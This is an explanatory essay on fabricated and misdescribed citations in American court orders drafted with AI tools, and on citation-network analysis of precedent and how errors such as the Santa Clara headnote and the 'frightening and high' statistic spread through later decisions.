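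Shahid pointed this out on appeal. Lynch did not respond, and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were bad. Seven were to cases the judges could not find, and four were to real decisions on other subjects. She gave two numbers for "Miller v. Miller", which was supposed to be about serving a missing spouse, and one of them belongs to a criminal appeal, *Miller v. State*. She also used an invented "Johnson v. Johnson" to ask that Shahid pay the costs of the appeal. Georgia courts have refused for more than 30 years to allow such costs under the statute she cited.

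Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing. Without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law and accepts the judge's factual rulings. Watkins and two colleagues decided that two non-existent cases in the order were enough to rebut the presumption. They vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and imposed a $2,500 penalty on Lynch, the most their rules allow. They made no finding about who had put the cases into the order. Volokh wrote that this was the first time he had seen a court say that a judge had cited non-existent cases.

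A much more serious case reached Georgia's Supreme Court the following year. Hannah Payne, who was serving life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, had asked the trial court for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, near Atlanta, wrote the briefs opposing the motion and then drafted the order denying it. According to *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), Leslie used AI software for both the briefs and the order and did not verify the cases it gave her. The trial court issued the order on 12 September 2025.

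At the March 2026 hearing of Payne's appeal, the justices asked Leslie whether the false citations had been in the draft she gave the trial judge. She said she did not believe so, because the order "was revised". The justices pointed out that the same cases were in her own briefs. Nine days later, she filed an affidavit admitting what she had done.

Repeated checks found more errors. The justices first identified nine citations in the order that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. Leslie then listed twelve more from her trial court briefs. The justices found that one of those twelve, "Bryant v. State", was also in the order and seems not to exist. They also found a misdescribed case in the order that nobody had listed, *Hamm v. State*, bringing the total there to at least eleven. Leslie also withdrew nine authorities from her Supreme Court brief.

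On 5 May 2026, the court vacated the order and admonished Leslie and her office. It also suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and required her to complete 12 extra hours of legal training. Two justices dissented from the admonishment of the office because the district attorney had apologised and already disciplined Leslie. The decision did not settle whether Payne should have a new trial, so nearly eight months after the trial court refused one, she was still waiting for a valid ruling.

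The justices urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully and to remember that a lawyer may have used AI to write them. Five weeks later, the Court of Appeals reviewed another such order, this time from the plaintiffs' side, in a race discrimination suit by three Black former principals against a Georgia school district. Elletson (2026), in *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*, reports that the judges overturned the order and held the district immune from some of the claims.

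Berman, in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, quotes the main passage of the appeals decision in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted an order that cited at least one invented case and misquoted others. It also relied on federal law about motions to dismiss, mixed up constitutional claims with employment discrimination, and ignored binding Georgia precedent. The appeals judges called it "regrettable" that the trial court had noticed none of this. Looking up the citations would have exposed the invented case, but not the missing precedent. The judge would have had to know the law or hear about the precedent from the opposing side.

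*Henry County* shows that the problem was not confined to one prosecutor or one divorce lawyer. It does not show that judges ignored the warning in *Payne*, because appeals take months and the trial judge must have signed the order well before May. All three orders come from Georgia, which may mean only that judges there have begun to look for the problem. An appeal does not always correct the error. In March, Berman wrote about a litigant who forfeited the objection that a court had relied on fictional cases.

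### AI in the judge's own chambers

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July, the company's lawyers wrote to him that it contained many mistakes. Grassley (2025) later summarised their complaints in a letter to Neals. The opinion contained quotations that were not in the decisions cited, and it described judges as having refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. It also attributed two statements to the defendants that, according to their lawyers, nobody had accused them of making.

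Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations* adds that the opinion got the outcomes of three cases backwards and that one case did not exist in the New York court named in its citation, though a similar one existed in New Jersey. One of the false quotations was "classic evidence of scienter" (scienter is the intent to deceive that shareholders have to prove). Most of these errors are misdescriptions, so someone who checked only that the cases existed would have missed nearly all of them.

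Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and had it removed from the docket, the public list of documents in the case. On 19 August he issued a new opinion refusing to dismiss the suit. He did not say publicly how the errors had arisen until Grassley asked. In a letter to the judiciary's administrators, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research, without permission and against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. He wrote that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that an early draft had reached the docket before any review.

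The account is plausible, but it is the only one available, and Neals did not explain how an unreviewed draft came to be published under his name. If he is right, the review might well have caught the errors, and the weak point was the filing step.

Neals and Grassley also disagree about the replacement opinion. Grassley complained that it did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to a footnote on its tenth page, where he had written that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and had withdrawn it. The part of the footnote that Neals quotes does not mention false quotations or AI.

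Errors that start in chambers are especially hard to stop, because the parties see the opinion only after the judge has issued it. A lawyer who then spots a false quotation has to tell the judge who will decide the rest of the case. CorMedix's lawyers did so without mentioning AI. By then the opinion had been public for three weeks. Shareholders suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited it in their own case in New Jersey federal court, and Outlook's lawyers had to warn the judge there that it was unreliable.

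Another judge, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, issued a restraining order on 20 July 2025 after a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that even the corrected version cited a case that does not exist.

### What courts now require of themselves

On 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals withdrew his opinion, the federal judiciary sent all its judges and staff interim guidance on AI. A task force of judges and court staff wrote the guidance, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described to the Senate that October. The task force advises judges not to hand decisions over to AI, to be extremely careful when using it on new legal questions, and to verify everything it produces. Judges remain accountable for work done with its help and should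 consider whether to disclose that they used it. The task force also encourages courts to define which tasks AI may be used for.

The Administrative Office calls all of this "suggestions" and described no way to enforce it. It also keeps no national count of cases in which judges have acted over AI errors in lawyers' filings. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for American judges in the Sedona Conference's law journal, is likewise general advice.

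Grassley's inquiry had more effect on the two judges. On 6 October 2025, he sent Neals eight questions, including which AI tools his staff had used, what checking they had done, and why the original opinion was no longer public. He also wrote to Wingate. Until then, the public knew about AI in the CorMedix opinion only from an unnamed person quoted in the press. Both judges replied within about two weeks and described new rules for their chambers, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* summarises.

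Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one and strengthened his review process. The intern had already broken the spoken ban, so it is unclear how much a written one will help. Neals also exempts ordinary research tools with built-in AI, because their users can't avoid it, but those tools make mistakes too. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and some law professors thought courts would gain more by learning to use AI than by banning it.

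Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft. His staff must also print every case cited and attach the copies to the final version. The printing rule is better than a ban because nobody can print a case that does not exist. It also puts the real text in front of the judge, although a misdescribed case will still get through if nobody reads the printout.

Nobody outside the two chambers checks whether the staff follow these rules. Grassley asked for permanent national policies and warned that Congress would step in if the judiciary did not fix the problem. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving a separate federal effort to write AI rules, after objections about the burden on lawyers and arguments over how to define AI.

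Some state courts have gone further. The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains mandatory requirements. Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* reports that these requirements cover all of the system's judges and employees and limit which AI models they may use for court work. PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025) lists California, Delaware, Illinois and Arizona as having adopted similar guidelines within the previous year. Court administrators can enforce a mandatory policy, but only if they find out that a judge or clerk has broken it. With an AI-assisted draft, the first sign may be a mistake in a published ruling.

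Some trial judges make the lawyers who write proposed orders responsible for checking the citations in them. In July 2026, David Emadi, a judge in Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, issued the *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026). It requires anyone who uses AI on a brief or a proposed order to name the tool and to certify, under penalty of perjury, that every citation is accurate and that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for. Emadi can strike a filing or punish its author for breaking the rule, but the order sets out no procedure for checking the certificates. Ellerbe (2026), another Fulton County judge, had issued an order on AI in filings in June 2026.

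The rule also has a gap, because only people who used AI have to certify anything. The K&L Gates lawyers in Lacey's case did not know that AI had produced their research, so under a rule like Emadi's they would have filed the same brief without a certificate. Requiring the certificate from everyone would close that gap.

The Georgia Supreme Court went furthest in *Payne*, ordering that the new ruling must not be written by either side's lawyers or contain false citations. In *Shahid*, the Court of Appeals required a new hearing but did not say who should write the order. Someone may well check compliance this time, because Payne can appeal again if she loses, which would put the new order before the justices. But the ban on lawyers writing the ruling applies only to her case, and for everyone else the justices only encouraged trial judges to read proposed orders carefully. A general ban would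 close this route, but trial judges would then have to find time to write the orders themselves.

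## How citations connect cases and concentrate authority

An opinion that contains a false authority joins a record that other judges search and cite. How much the error matters depends partly on how the decisions in that record cite one another. Researchers study these citations as a network in which each decision is a point, with an arrow to every decision it cites. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, counting citations to measure a precedent's influence was a new idea when William Landes and Richard Posner tried it in 1976. Network analysis also accounts for which decisions the citations come from.

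### Counts, authorities and hubs

The two simplest measures are the number of citations a decision receives and the number it makes. Both count all citations equally, so a citation from a landmark decision adds as much as one from a forgotten opinion.

Legal researchers borrowed a better measure from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, who published it in 1998 to rank web pages. It gives each decision an authority score, which is high if decisions with high hub scores cite it, and a hub score, which is high if it cites decisions with high authority scores. Because each score depends on the other, a computer starts every decision with a hub score of 1, calculates the authority scores, uses those to calculate new hub scores, and repeats until the scores stop changing.

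In symbols, A is a square table with a row and a column for every decision. It has a 1 wherever the decision in the row cites the decision in the column, and a 0 everywhere else. The authority scores form a list, a, and the hub scores form a list, h. Each round consists of two steps:

a = Aᵀh, then h = Aa

Aᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The first step sets each decision's authority score to the sum of the hub scores of the decisions that cite it. The second sets each decision's hub score to the sum of the authority scores of the decisions it cites. The computer then rescales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, because otherwise the numbers would grow in every round.

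### Five cases worked by hand

Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Network Analysis and the Law*, illustrate the method with five U.S. Supreme Court decisions on abortion. They are *Roe v. Wade* (1973), *Akron v. Akron Center for Reproductive Health* (1983), *Thornburgh v. American College* (1986), *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services* (1989) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). Each one cites all the earlier ones, so the table A looks like this:

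| Citing case | *Roe* | *Akron* | *Thornburgh* | *Webster* | *Casey* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Roe* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Akron* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Thornburgh* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Webster* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Casey* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every hub score starts at 1, so the first authority scores are the column totals: 4 for *Roe*, 3 for *Akron*, 2 for *Thornburgh*, 1 for *Webster* and 0 for *Casey*. *Akron* cites only *Roe*, so its hub score is 4. *Thornburgh* cites *Roe* and *Akron*, so its hub score is 4 + 3 = 7. *Webster* gets 9 and *Casey* 10. In the second round, *Roe*'s authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the four cases that cite it, 4 + 7 + 9 + 10 = 30, and *Akron*'s is 7 + 9 + 10 = 26. Rescaling can wait until the end because it multiplies every score in a list by the same number.

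| Case | Authority, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, rescaled | Final hub score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Roe* | 4 | 30 | 246 | 0.66 | 0 |
| *Akron* | 3 | 26 | 216 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *Thornburgh* | 2 | 19 | 160 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| *Webster* | 1 | 10 | 85 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| *Casey* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

After three rounds, the authority scores match their final values to two decimal places. *Roe*'s 0.66 is meaningful only relative to the other scores, so Fowler and colleagues rank the cases instead of comparing the raw numbers. *Casey* scores 0 because the example includes no later cases that could cite it. Every new decision also starts at 0.

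In a network this small, the ranking matches a simple count of citations, but in the full network of Supreme Court cases it may not. *Thornburgh* cites fewer earlier decisions than *Webster* (73 versus 88) but has a higher hub score because the cases it cites have higher authority scores.

The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* and *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). The data in these studies end before that decision, and overruling a case does not remove existing citations to it.

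### Which Supreme Court cases carry the weight

Fowler and colleagues built the full citation network from 26,681 majority opinions that the Supreme Court issued between 1791 and 2005. They took the citations from Shepard's, one of the main citators. Opinions received an average of 9.1 citations from later opinions, but half received five or fewer, a quarter received at most two, and one received 355.

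They then tested whether a case's scores in one year predicted its citations in the next. In a model with both measures, an increase of one standard deviation in a case's authority score raised the probability that the Supreme Court would cite it in a given year by 51.4%. The same increase in its citation count raised the probability by 32.3%. Authority scores therefore provide information beyond citation counts. Their advantage was smaller outside the Supreme Court, and citation counts were better at predicting citations by the federal courts of appeals.

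The scores also agree well with expert opinion. *The authority of Supreme Court precedent* (Fowler and Jeon, 2008) uses a slightly different collection of 30,288 opinions and 220,500 citations. The ten cases with the highest authority scores all appeared on at least one of three published lists of important decisions. One of the ten, the free speech case *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), was missing from the 1979 edition of a standard guide but appeared in the 1997 edition. Its score was already among the top ten when Fowler and Jeon used only cases from before 1979.

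The cases with the most authority also change as the Court hears different kinds of disputes. In 1955, 19 of the 20 highest-scoring cases dealt with the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. By 2005, most of the top 20 were about the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion.

Leicht, Clarkson and colleagues (2007), in *Large-scale structure of time evolving citation networks*, found that these shifts tend to come suddenly. They used a program to sort Supreme Court cases into two groups by how many citations each case had received in each year. The groups separated nearly all the cases from before 1937 from nearly all the later ones. That year, during a confrontation with President Franklin Roosevelt, the Court stopped striking down his economic laws. When they asked for four groups, the program picked out the years from 1897 to 1937, which historians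 call the *Lochner* era after a 1905 decision against limits on working hours.

Some division by date would appear even if the law had never changed course, because judges mostly cite fairly recent cases. But a second method, which groups cases by their links to one another, also found a break near 1937. Leicht and colleagues tracked the average age of the ten cases with the highest authority scores. It rose for decades while the same cases kept the highest scores, and fell when much younger cases replaced them. The drops were sharp around 1900 and 1970 and smaller around 1940.

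### How precedents age

The Court's habit of citing precedent developed over time. Bommarito, Katz and colleagues (2009) note in *Distance Measures for Dynamic Citation Networks* that the Court seldom cited its own decisions in its early years, partly because it had few to cite. Fowler and Jeon found that by 1900 about 90% of its opinions cited at least one earlier case.

Courts cite a precedent less often as it ages. Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, found that the citation rate at the Supreme Court falls by about 81% between a case's first year and its twentieth. Fowler and Jeon found that authority scores take 25 to 27 years on average to peak. The two results are compatible because Black and Spriggs measure new citations in each year, while an authority score reflects all the citations a case has collected so far, a total that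 keeps growing long after the yearly number has dropped.

After the peak, the scores of cases on the experts' lists fell by 53% over 30 years, and those of other cases fell by 69%. A citation count can't show this decline because it never goes down. *Dennis v. United States* (1951) and *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), both about the prosecution of suspected communists, began to lose authority around 1973. Their counts stopped rising, while the cases that had cited them were losing weight as hubs.

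Fowler and Jeon found that the scores of overruled cases did not fall right away, probably because the Court kept citing them together with the decisions that replaced them. The newer decisions took about ten years to overtake the overruled cases.

### Central cases with low scores

Some cases that lawyers treat as central have surprisingly low authority scores. *Casey* replaced *Roe*'s rules, which depended on the stage of pregnancy, with the test of whether a law places an "undue burden" on a woman seeking an abortion. Courts applied that test for 30 years. Yet in Fowler and Jeon's data, which end in 2002, *Casey* has a raw authority score of 0.005, compared with 0.058 for *Roe*. *Casey* was ten years old by then, and only 12 later Supreme Court opinions had cited it. The network also leaves out the lower courts, which applied the test most often. *Casey* ranks higher than its raw score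 suggests because most cases score close to zero. Fowler and colleagues, whose data run to 2005, place it in the top 3%.

*Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which declared segregated public schools unconstitutional, also rose slowly in score. Ten years after each decision, *Roe*'s score was more than twice *Brown*'s. Fowler and Jeon attribute this to *Brown*'s failure to set a legal standard that courts could apply in later cases. The scores measure how much later opinions use a decision, which can differ greatly from its historical or public importance.

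*Network Analysis in the Legal Domain* (Koniaris, Anagnostopoulos and Vassiliou, 2015) summarises several studies of other courts, which give broadly similar results. In Canada, citation counts and PageRank, a related score that Google used to rank web pages, predict how often people will open a case on the free legal website. A study of the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the court builds up authority in much the same way as national courts. A sample of 15,053 Dutch Supreme Court cases matched the American results, but another researcher, van Opijnen, doubted that counts, PageRank or hub and authority scores are the best measures of legal authority.

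In a civil-law country, courts mostly cite legislation. Ovcharov (2026), in *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph from 100 Million Ukrainian Court Decisions*, extracted 502 million citations from Ukrainian judgments. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the share that refer to other cases, 2.2% and 13.2%. One article of the Ukrainian constitution ranks 42nd by number of citations but third by PageRank, a network score, because it connects several areas of law.

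A precedent can be cited often because it has failed to end the disputes it was meant to settle. Since a 2004 reform, Brazil's Supreme Court has been able to issue short "binding precedents" to settle recurring questions, including one that limits the use of handcuffs. In *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court via case classification*, Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues (2025) expected that citations to each precedent would rise and then fall as the dispute died down. Instead, citations to the five heavily cited precedents they studied kept rising because the disputes kept reaching the court.

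### The hourglass

Another way to measure concentration is to count the chains of citations that pass through each case, as Sabrin and Dovrolis (2017) do for networks in *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks*. A chain starts at a case that cites nothing else in the collection and moves forward in time, with each case citing the one before, until it reaches a case that nothing else in the collection cites. In the five-case example, every chain starts at *Roe* and ends at *Casey*, and can include or skip each of the three cases in between, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 chains. *Roe* is on all eight, while *Akron* is on four.

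Sabrin and Dovrolis collected the Supreme Court's abortion decisions and every Supreme Court decision that cites them or that they cite, 1,502 cases in all. They removed the case that lay on the most citation chains, recounted the chains, and repeated this until the removed cases accounted for 95% of the original chains. This took four cases, all of them on Cornell University's list of landmark decisions. For pension disputes, it took 11 of 1,290 cases. The researchers call this structure an hourglass because a few cases in the middle connect many old cases at the bottom to many recent ones at the top.

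A comparison network linked the oldest cases directly to the newest, with the same number of chains but no cases in between. Covering 95% of the chains in that network would take nearly 30 abortion cases and about 100 pension cases. The narrow waist therefore comes from the intermediate decisions that later ones reuse.

Most chains can pass through a few cases even if most cases do not depend on them. Chains multiply quickly where cases cite one another densely, so a few cases in a dense area can together cover nearly all the chains. In the pension network, only 48% of the cases that lie on any chain connect to the waist, compared with 82% in the abortion network. A chain also shows only that each case cited the one before it, perhaps for a different point each time.

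### What an arrow leaves out

Bommarito and colleagues explain why this last limitation is hard to avoid. A document can contain several ideas, and its author cannot control which of them later authors will cite it for. If one decision cites a case on the merits and another cites it on a procedural point, the two citations appear in the network as identical arrows.

The arrows also don't show whether the later court agreed. *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* points out that the main network studies count positive, negative and neutral citations together. In the five-case example, *Casey* raises the scores of *Akron* and *Thornburgh* even though it overruled parts of both. The California court that quoted *Mata* with approval and the Wyoming court that distinguished it would also count equally. Citators add signals for negative treatment, but these network scores do not use them.

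Fowler and Jeon defend counting every citation because even one that disagrees with a case shows that the judge thought the case mattered. *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which allowed racial segregation, is more important than most other overruled decisions, although no court has relied on it for a long time. This is a good argument for using the scores to measure relevance, but a high score does not show that a case is still good law.

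An arrow also does not show how closely the judge considered the cited case. Fowler and colleagues note that the average case is cited about nine times, and that the later opinion follows, distinguishes or otherwise discusses it in substance in only about one of those citations. The rest appear in passing or in lists. A judge may have read every case in such a list or copied the whole list from a brief.

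### Adding a false authority to the example

Suppose that a court issues a sixth abortion decision, and that its only citation is false.

If the cited case is fabricated, the network gains two points, the new decision and the invented case, with one arrow between them. No other decision cites either one. In the first round, the invented case gets an authority score of 1 and *Roe* gets 4. The invented case stays at 1 in the second and third rounds, while *Roe* rises to 30 and then 246. After rescaling, the invented case's score shrinks towards zero, and the scores of the five real cases do not change.

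If the new decision instead cites *Roe* for a rule that *Roe* does not contain, *Roe* gains a fifth citation and its authority score goes up. The new decision gets a hub score of 0.24, the same as *Akron*, which also cites only *Roe*. By this measure, a decision that rests entirely on a false description of precedent is as well grounded as one that describes precedent accurately.

| Score | Original five cases | New decision cites an invented case | New decision misdescribes *Roe* |
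|---|---|---|---|
| *Roe*, authority | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| *Akron*, authority | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| *Thornburgh*, authority | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| *Webster*, authority | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Invented case, authority | – | 0 | – |
| New decision, hub | – | 0 | 0.24 |

The contrast is weaker when the opinion containing the fabrication is well connected. If *Casey* had cited the invented case, that case would score 0.24, the same as *Webster*, because *Casey* would be the only opinion citing either one. The real cases would still be in the same order, and none of their scores would change by more than 0.03.

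The misdescribed landmark therefore distorts more than the fabricated case, though this is an inference from a tiny example, since none of these studies looked for false authorities. In the full network, where *Roe* had 82 citations by 2005, one more would hardly change its score. The greater distortion is that the false rule gains the standing of a real case, and anyone who looks up *Roe* will find that courts have cited it for decades.

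A fabricated case might not appear in the data. Fowler and colleagues started from the Supreme Court's list of its opinions, which would not include an invented one. Fowler and Jeon's program searched opinions for volume and page numbers, so it would have counted an invented name with a real number as a citation to whichever case is printed on that page. If a court had repeated the "Holliday" citation from the fake *Varghese* opinion, such a program would have credited it to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*.

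The misdescribed case could also be one of the four that together cover 95% of the chains in the abortion network. Lawyers know landmarks like these well, so someone may notice the mistake. A misdescribed case of middling rank may be more dangerous in practice, because it has enough citations to look reliable but lawyers know it less well.

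## How an error spreads from one decision to later ones

A citation network shows that one decision cited another, but not how the judge came to cite it. Judges often find a case through another case. A judge who needs a rule finds it in a recent opinion on the same question and copies both the rule and its citation into the new opinion. Reading the cited case would be safer, but the judge may assume the earlier judge already did. The line about the adversary system that Castel used in *Mata* had been passed on this way through two Second Circuit decisions, which caused no error because the words were genuine.

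If the first opinion misdescribes its source, later judges can spread the mistake by relying on that opinion. The second judge cites the source and the first opinion. A third can then cite the source and both opinions, and a fourth, seeing three authorities, has less reason to open any of them. The point looks better settled with each citation, although no later judge has checked it against the source.

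The rules of precedent help errors spread, because a district judge must follow a holding of the court of appeals above even if that court misread the case it relied on. Reading that case might reveal the mistake, but the judge would still have to apply the holding.

### Finding cases through other cases

The pattern of citations gives some idea of how many a judge could have copied from other cases. Clough, Gollings and colleagues (2013), in *Transitive reduction of citation networks*, took 25,376 U.S. Supreme Court cases and deleted every citation to a case that could also be reached indirectly through other citations. If case A cites both B and C, and B cites C, they deleted A's citation of C, because the judge writing A could have found C in B. This removed about 73% of the Court's 216,198 citations. *Schneider v. New Jersey* (1939) went from 144 citations to one, because the other 143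 cases also cited something that led back to it. Among American patents, where there is no reason to cite the same earlier invention twice, the same method removed only about 15% of citations.

The 73% is an upper limit on copying, since a justice can cite both B and C after reading both. For academic papers, Clough and colleagues describe an estimate of actual copying by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who studied how misprints in reference lists recur in later papers and concluded that authors had not read about 78% of what they cited. There seems to be no similar estimate for judges. *Time and Citation Networks* (2015) compares the justices to academic authors, who add older works of doubtful relevance to the recent ones they use. But justices have clerks to check citations, and losing parties have a reason to read opinions closely, so the share of citations that justices have not read is probably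 lower than it is for academics.

Moriano and Finke (2013), in *On the formation of structure in growing networks*, modelled this way of finding cases and fitted the model to the Supreme Court's citations up to 2002. In the model, each new case cites six earlier ones chosen at random. For each of those six, there is a 43% chance that the new case also cites one of the cases listed in it. A new case therefore makes 6 × 1.43 = 8.6 citations on average, close to the real figure of 8.5. The correlation between the model and the real network was 0.99 for the spread of citation counts and 0.88 for how densely neighbouring cases cite one another.

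About 30% of the citations in the model come through another case, but the share depends on how well known the cited case already is. If a case has k citations so far, its chance of getting one from the next decision is proportional to

6 + 0.3k

The 6 represents judges who pick the case directly, and 0.3k represents those who find it through one of the k decisions that cite it. The indirect route accounts for only about 5% of new citations when a case has one citation, half when it has 20, and five-sixths when it has 100. A mistake about a little-known case should therefore spread slowly at first, with copying becoming the main route only once the case has been cited often.

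Moriano and Finke conclude that a case can collect citations without judges having approved of it, provided judges pick cases more or less at random and follow up the references. This process could produce the citation network, but other processes might too. The model also ignores subject and age, although the Court cites old precedents much less than new ones. A justice who finds a case through another one may also well read it.

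### The headnote in *Santa Clara*

In the 1880s, the Southern Pacific Railroad refused to pay a California tax that treated railroads' property less favourably than individuals' property. It argued that the tax violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises every "person" the equal protection of the laws. The states had ratified the amendment after the Civil War to protect freed slaves, but the railroad said that "person" included corporations as well. In May 1886 the Supreme Court ruled for the railroad because the state had wrongly counted the fences beside the track in its valuation. It did not rule on the constitutional argument.

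The headnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific R. Co.* begins with the statement that the defendant corporations "are persons within the intent of the clause". A headnote is a summary that the Court's reporter of decisions, an official who publishes the opinions, put in front of each opinion. It is not part of the opinion and has no legal force. Courts across the country still cited the case for a point that, a historian of the subject said in a WOSU interview (2018), "the court never said" in its opinion.

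The reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis, based the headnote on what Chief Justice Morrison Waite had told the lawyers before the argument. Waite had said that the Court did not want to hear about the question because all the justices thought that the amendment applied to corporations. Davis wrote to Waite to check his note of this. Waite confirmed it and left him to decide whether to mention it, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decision". The headnote therefore reported the justices' view accurately but wrongly presented it as something they had decided.

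The official reports soon contradicted each other. In 1888, the summary of another California railroad tax case, reproduced by Justia, described the constitutional questions in *Santa Clara* as "argued (and not decided)". The same year, in *Pembina Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania*, the Court itself treated corporations as persons under the amendment. In January 1889, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Minneapolis & St. Louis Ry. Co. v. Beckwith*, Justice Stephen Field wrote of this rule, "It was so held in Santa Clara". According to *‘Corporations Are People’ Is Built on an Incredible 19th-Century Lie*, Field knew that *Santa Clara* had not decided the question. He had rebuked his colleagues in 1886 for leaving it open. The summary of his *Beckwith* opinion lists both *Santa Clara* and *Pembina* as "followed", so a reader would count two precedents where there was only one.

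After that, even opponents of the rule repeated the mistake. In a 1938 dissent, Justice Hugo Black argued that the amendment did not protect corporations at all, but he accepted that the Court had "decided for the first time" in *Santa Clara* (1886) that it did. In 1978 the majority in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* called the point "settled for almost a century". *The Real Significance of Citizens United* (Front Porch Republic, 2017) traces that claim to *Santa Clara*.

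The headnote's effect on the law is less clear. The law professor Adam Winkler (2018), in *We the Corporations*, reports that between 1868 and 1912 the Supreme Court decided 312 Fourteenth Amendment cases about the rights of corporations and 28 about the rights of African Americans. Harkins, in a law review article, titles one section "The Erroneous Headnote that Became Law". But the justices already held the view that Davis recorded, and *Pembina* reached the same result within two years, so the false citation probably did more to make the rule look old and unquestioned than to create it. Winkler also thinks that personhood played only a secondary part, because the Court more often treated a corporation as a group of people asserting their own rights.

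### "Frightening and high"

In *McKune v. Lile* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against Robert Lile, a Kansas prisoner who had refused to list his past sexual activities for a treatment programme because the list could have been used to prosecute him. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, stated that the reoffending rate of untreated sex offenders "has been estimated to be as high as 80%", and called the risk "frightening and high". A year later, in *Smith v. Doe*, the Court upheld Alaska's public register of sex offenders. Kennedy, now writing for a majority, quoted his own words from *McKune* to describe sex offenders in general, without the qualifications "untreated" and "estimated".

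*Frightening and High* (Ellman and Ellman, 2015) traces the number to its origin. *McKune* cites a 1988 guide for people who treat imprisoned sex offenders, which a Justice Department agency published with a note that the views were the authors' own. The guide's only source for the number was a 1986 article in *Psychology Today*, a popular magazine, which says, without giving a source, that up to 80% of untreated offenders commit more crimes. The article's writer was a counsellor who ran a treatment programme in an Oregon prison and used the number to show how well his programme worked. Kennedy probably took the reference from the federal government's brief supporting Kansas. *Reason* reports that the counsellor has since repudiated the figure and is "appalled" that it still has influence.

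By 2015, Ellman and Ellman had found the phrase in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs in 101 cases. *Dubious Data Belies Supreme Court's Stance on Repeat Sex Offenders* later counted more than 100 lower-court opinions. The Iowa Supreme Court relied on the phrase to uphold limits on where offenders could live. It wrote that "numerous authorities" had acknowledged the risk, but cited only *Smith*. In Kansas, a 25-year-old man challenged a sentence of lifetime supervision for consensual sex with a 15-year-old. Although a state psychologist testified that he was unlikely to reoffend, the Kansas Supreme Court upheld the sentence and quoted *Smith*.

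A second claim was attributed to a more authoritative source as it was repeated. A Texas politician told a 1998 conference that she liked to say that sex offenders were the least likely criminals to be cured and the most likely to reoffend. The Justice Department published the conference speeches with a disclaimer, but the government's brief in *Smith* presented the remark as the department's own finding. A California ballot initiative then attributed the claim to a Justice Department report, and the California Supreme Court repeated that attribution in 2015.

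The measured rates are far lower than 80%. Ellman and Ellman rely on an analysis that combined 21 studies of nearly 8,000 offenders, followed for 8.2 years on average. Of those a standard test classed as high-risk, nearly 20% committed a new sex offence within five years and 32% within 15. For low-risk offenders the figures were about 2.5% and 5%. The studies counted only new charges or convictions, so they miss unreported crimes, but there would have to be a very large number of those to bring the average near 80%.

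Most of the judges who quoted the phrase cited a real case accurately, so this is not a false authority in the usual sense. A judge who opened *Smith* would have found the words as quoted, and would have had to go back through three more documents to discover that nothing supported them. With *Santa Clara*, reading past the headnote would have been enough to find the error. Mistakes probably last longest when a quick look seems to confirm them.

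### A rough estimate

The expected number of repetitions of a false authority, R, depends on three quantities:

R = n × c × (1 − d)

Here n is the number of later decisions that cite the first one on the relevant point, c is the chance that such a decision repeats the false authority without anyone opening it, and d is the chance that somebody catches the error in time to prevent the repetition.

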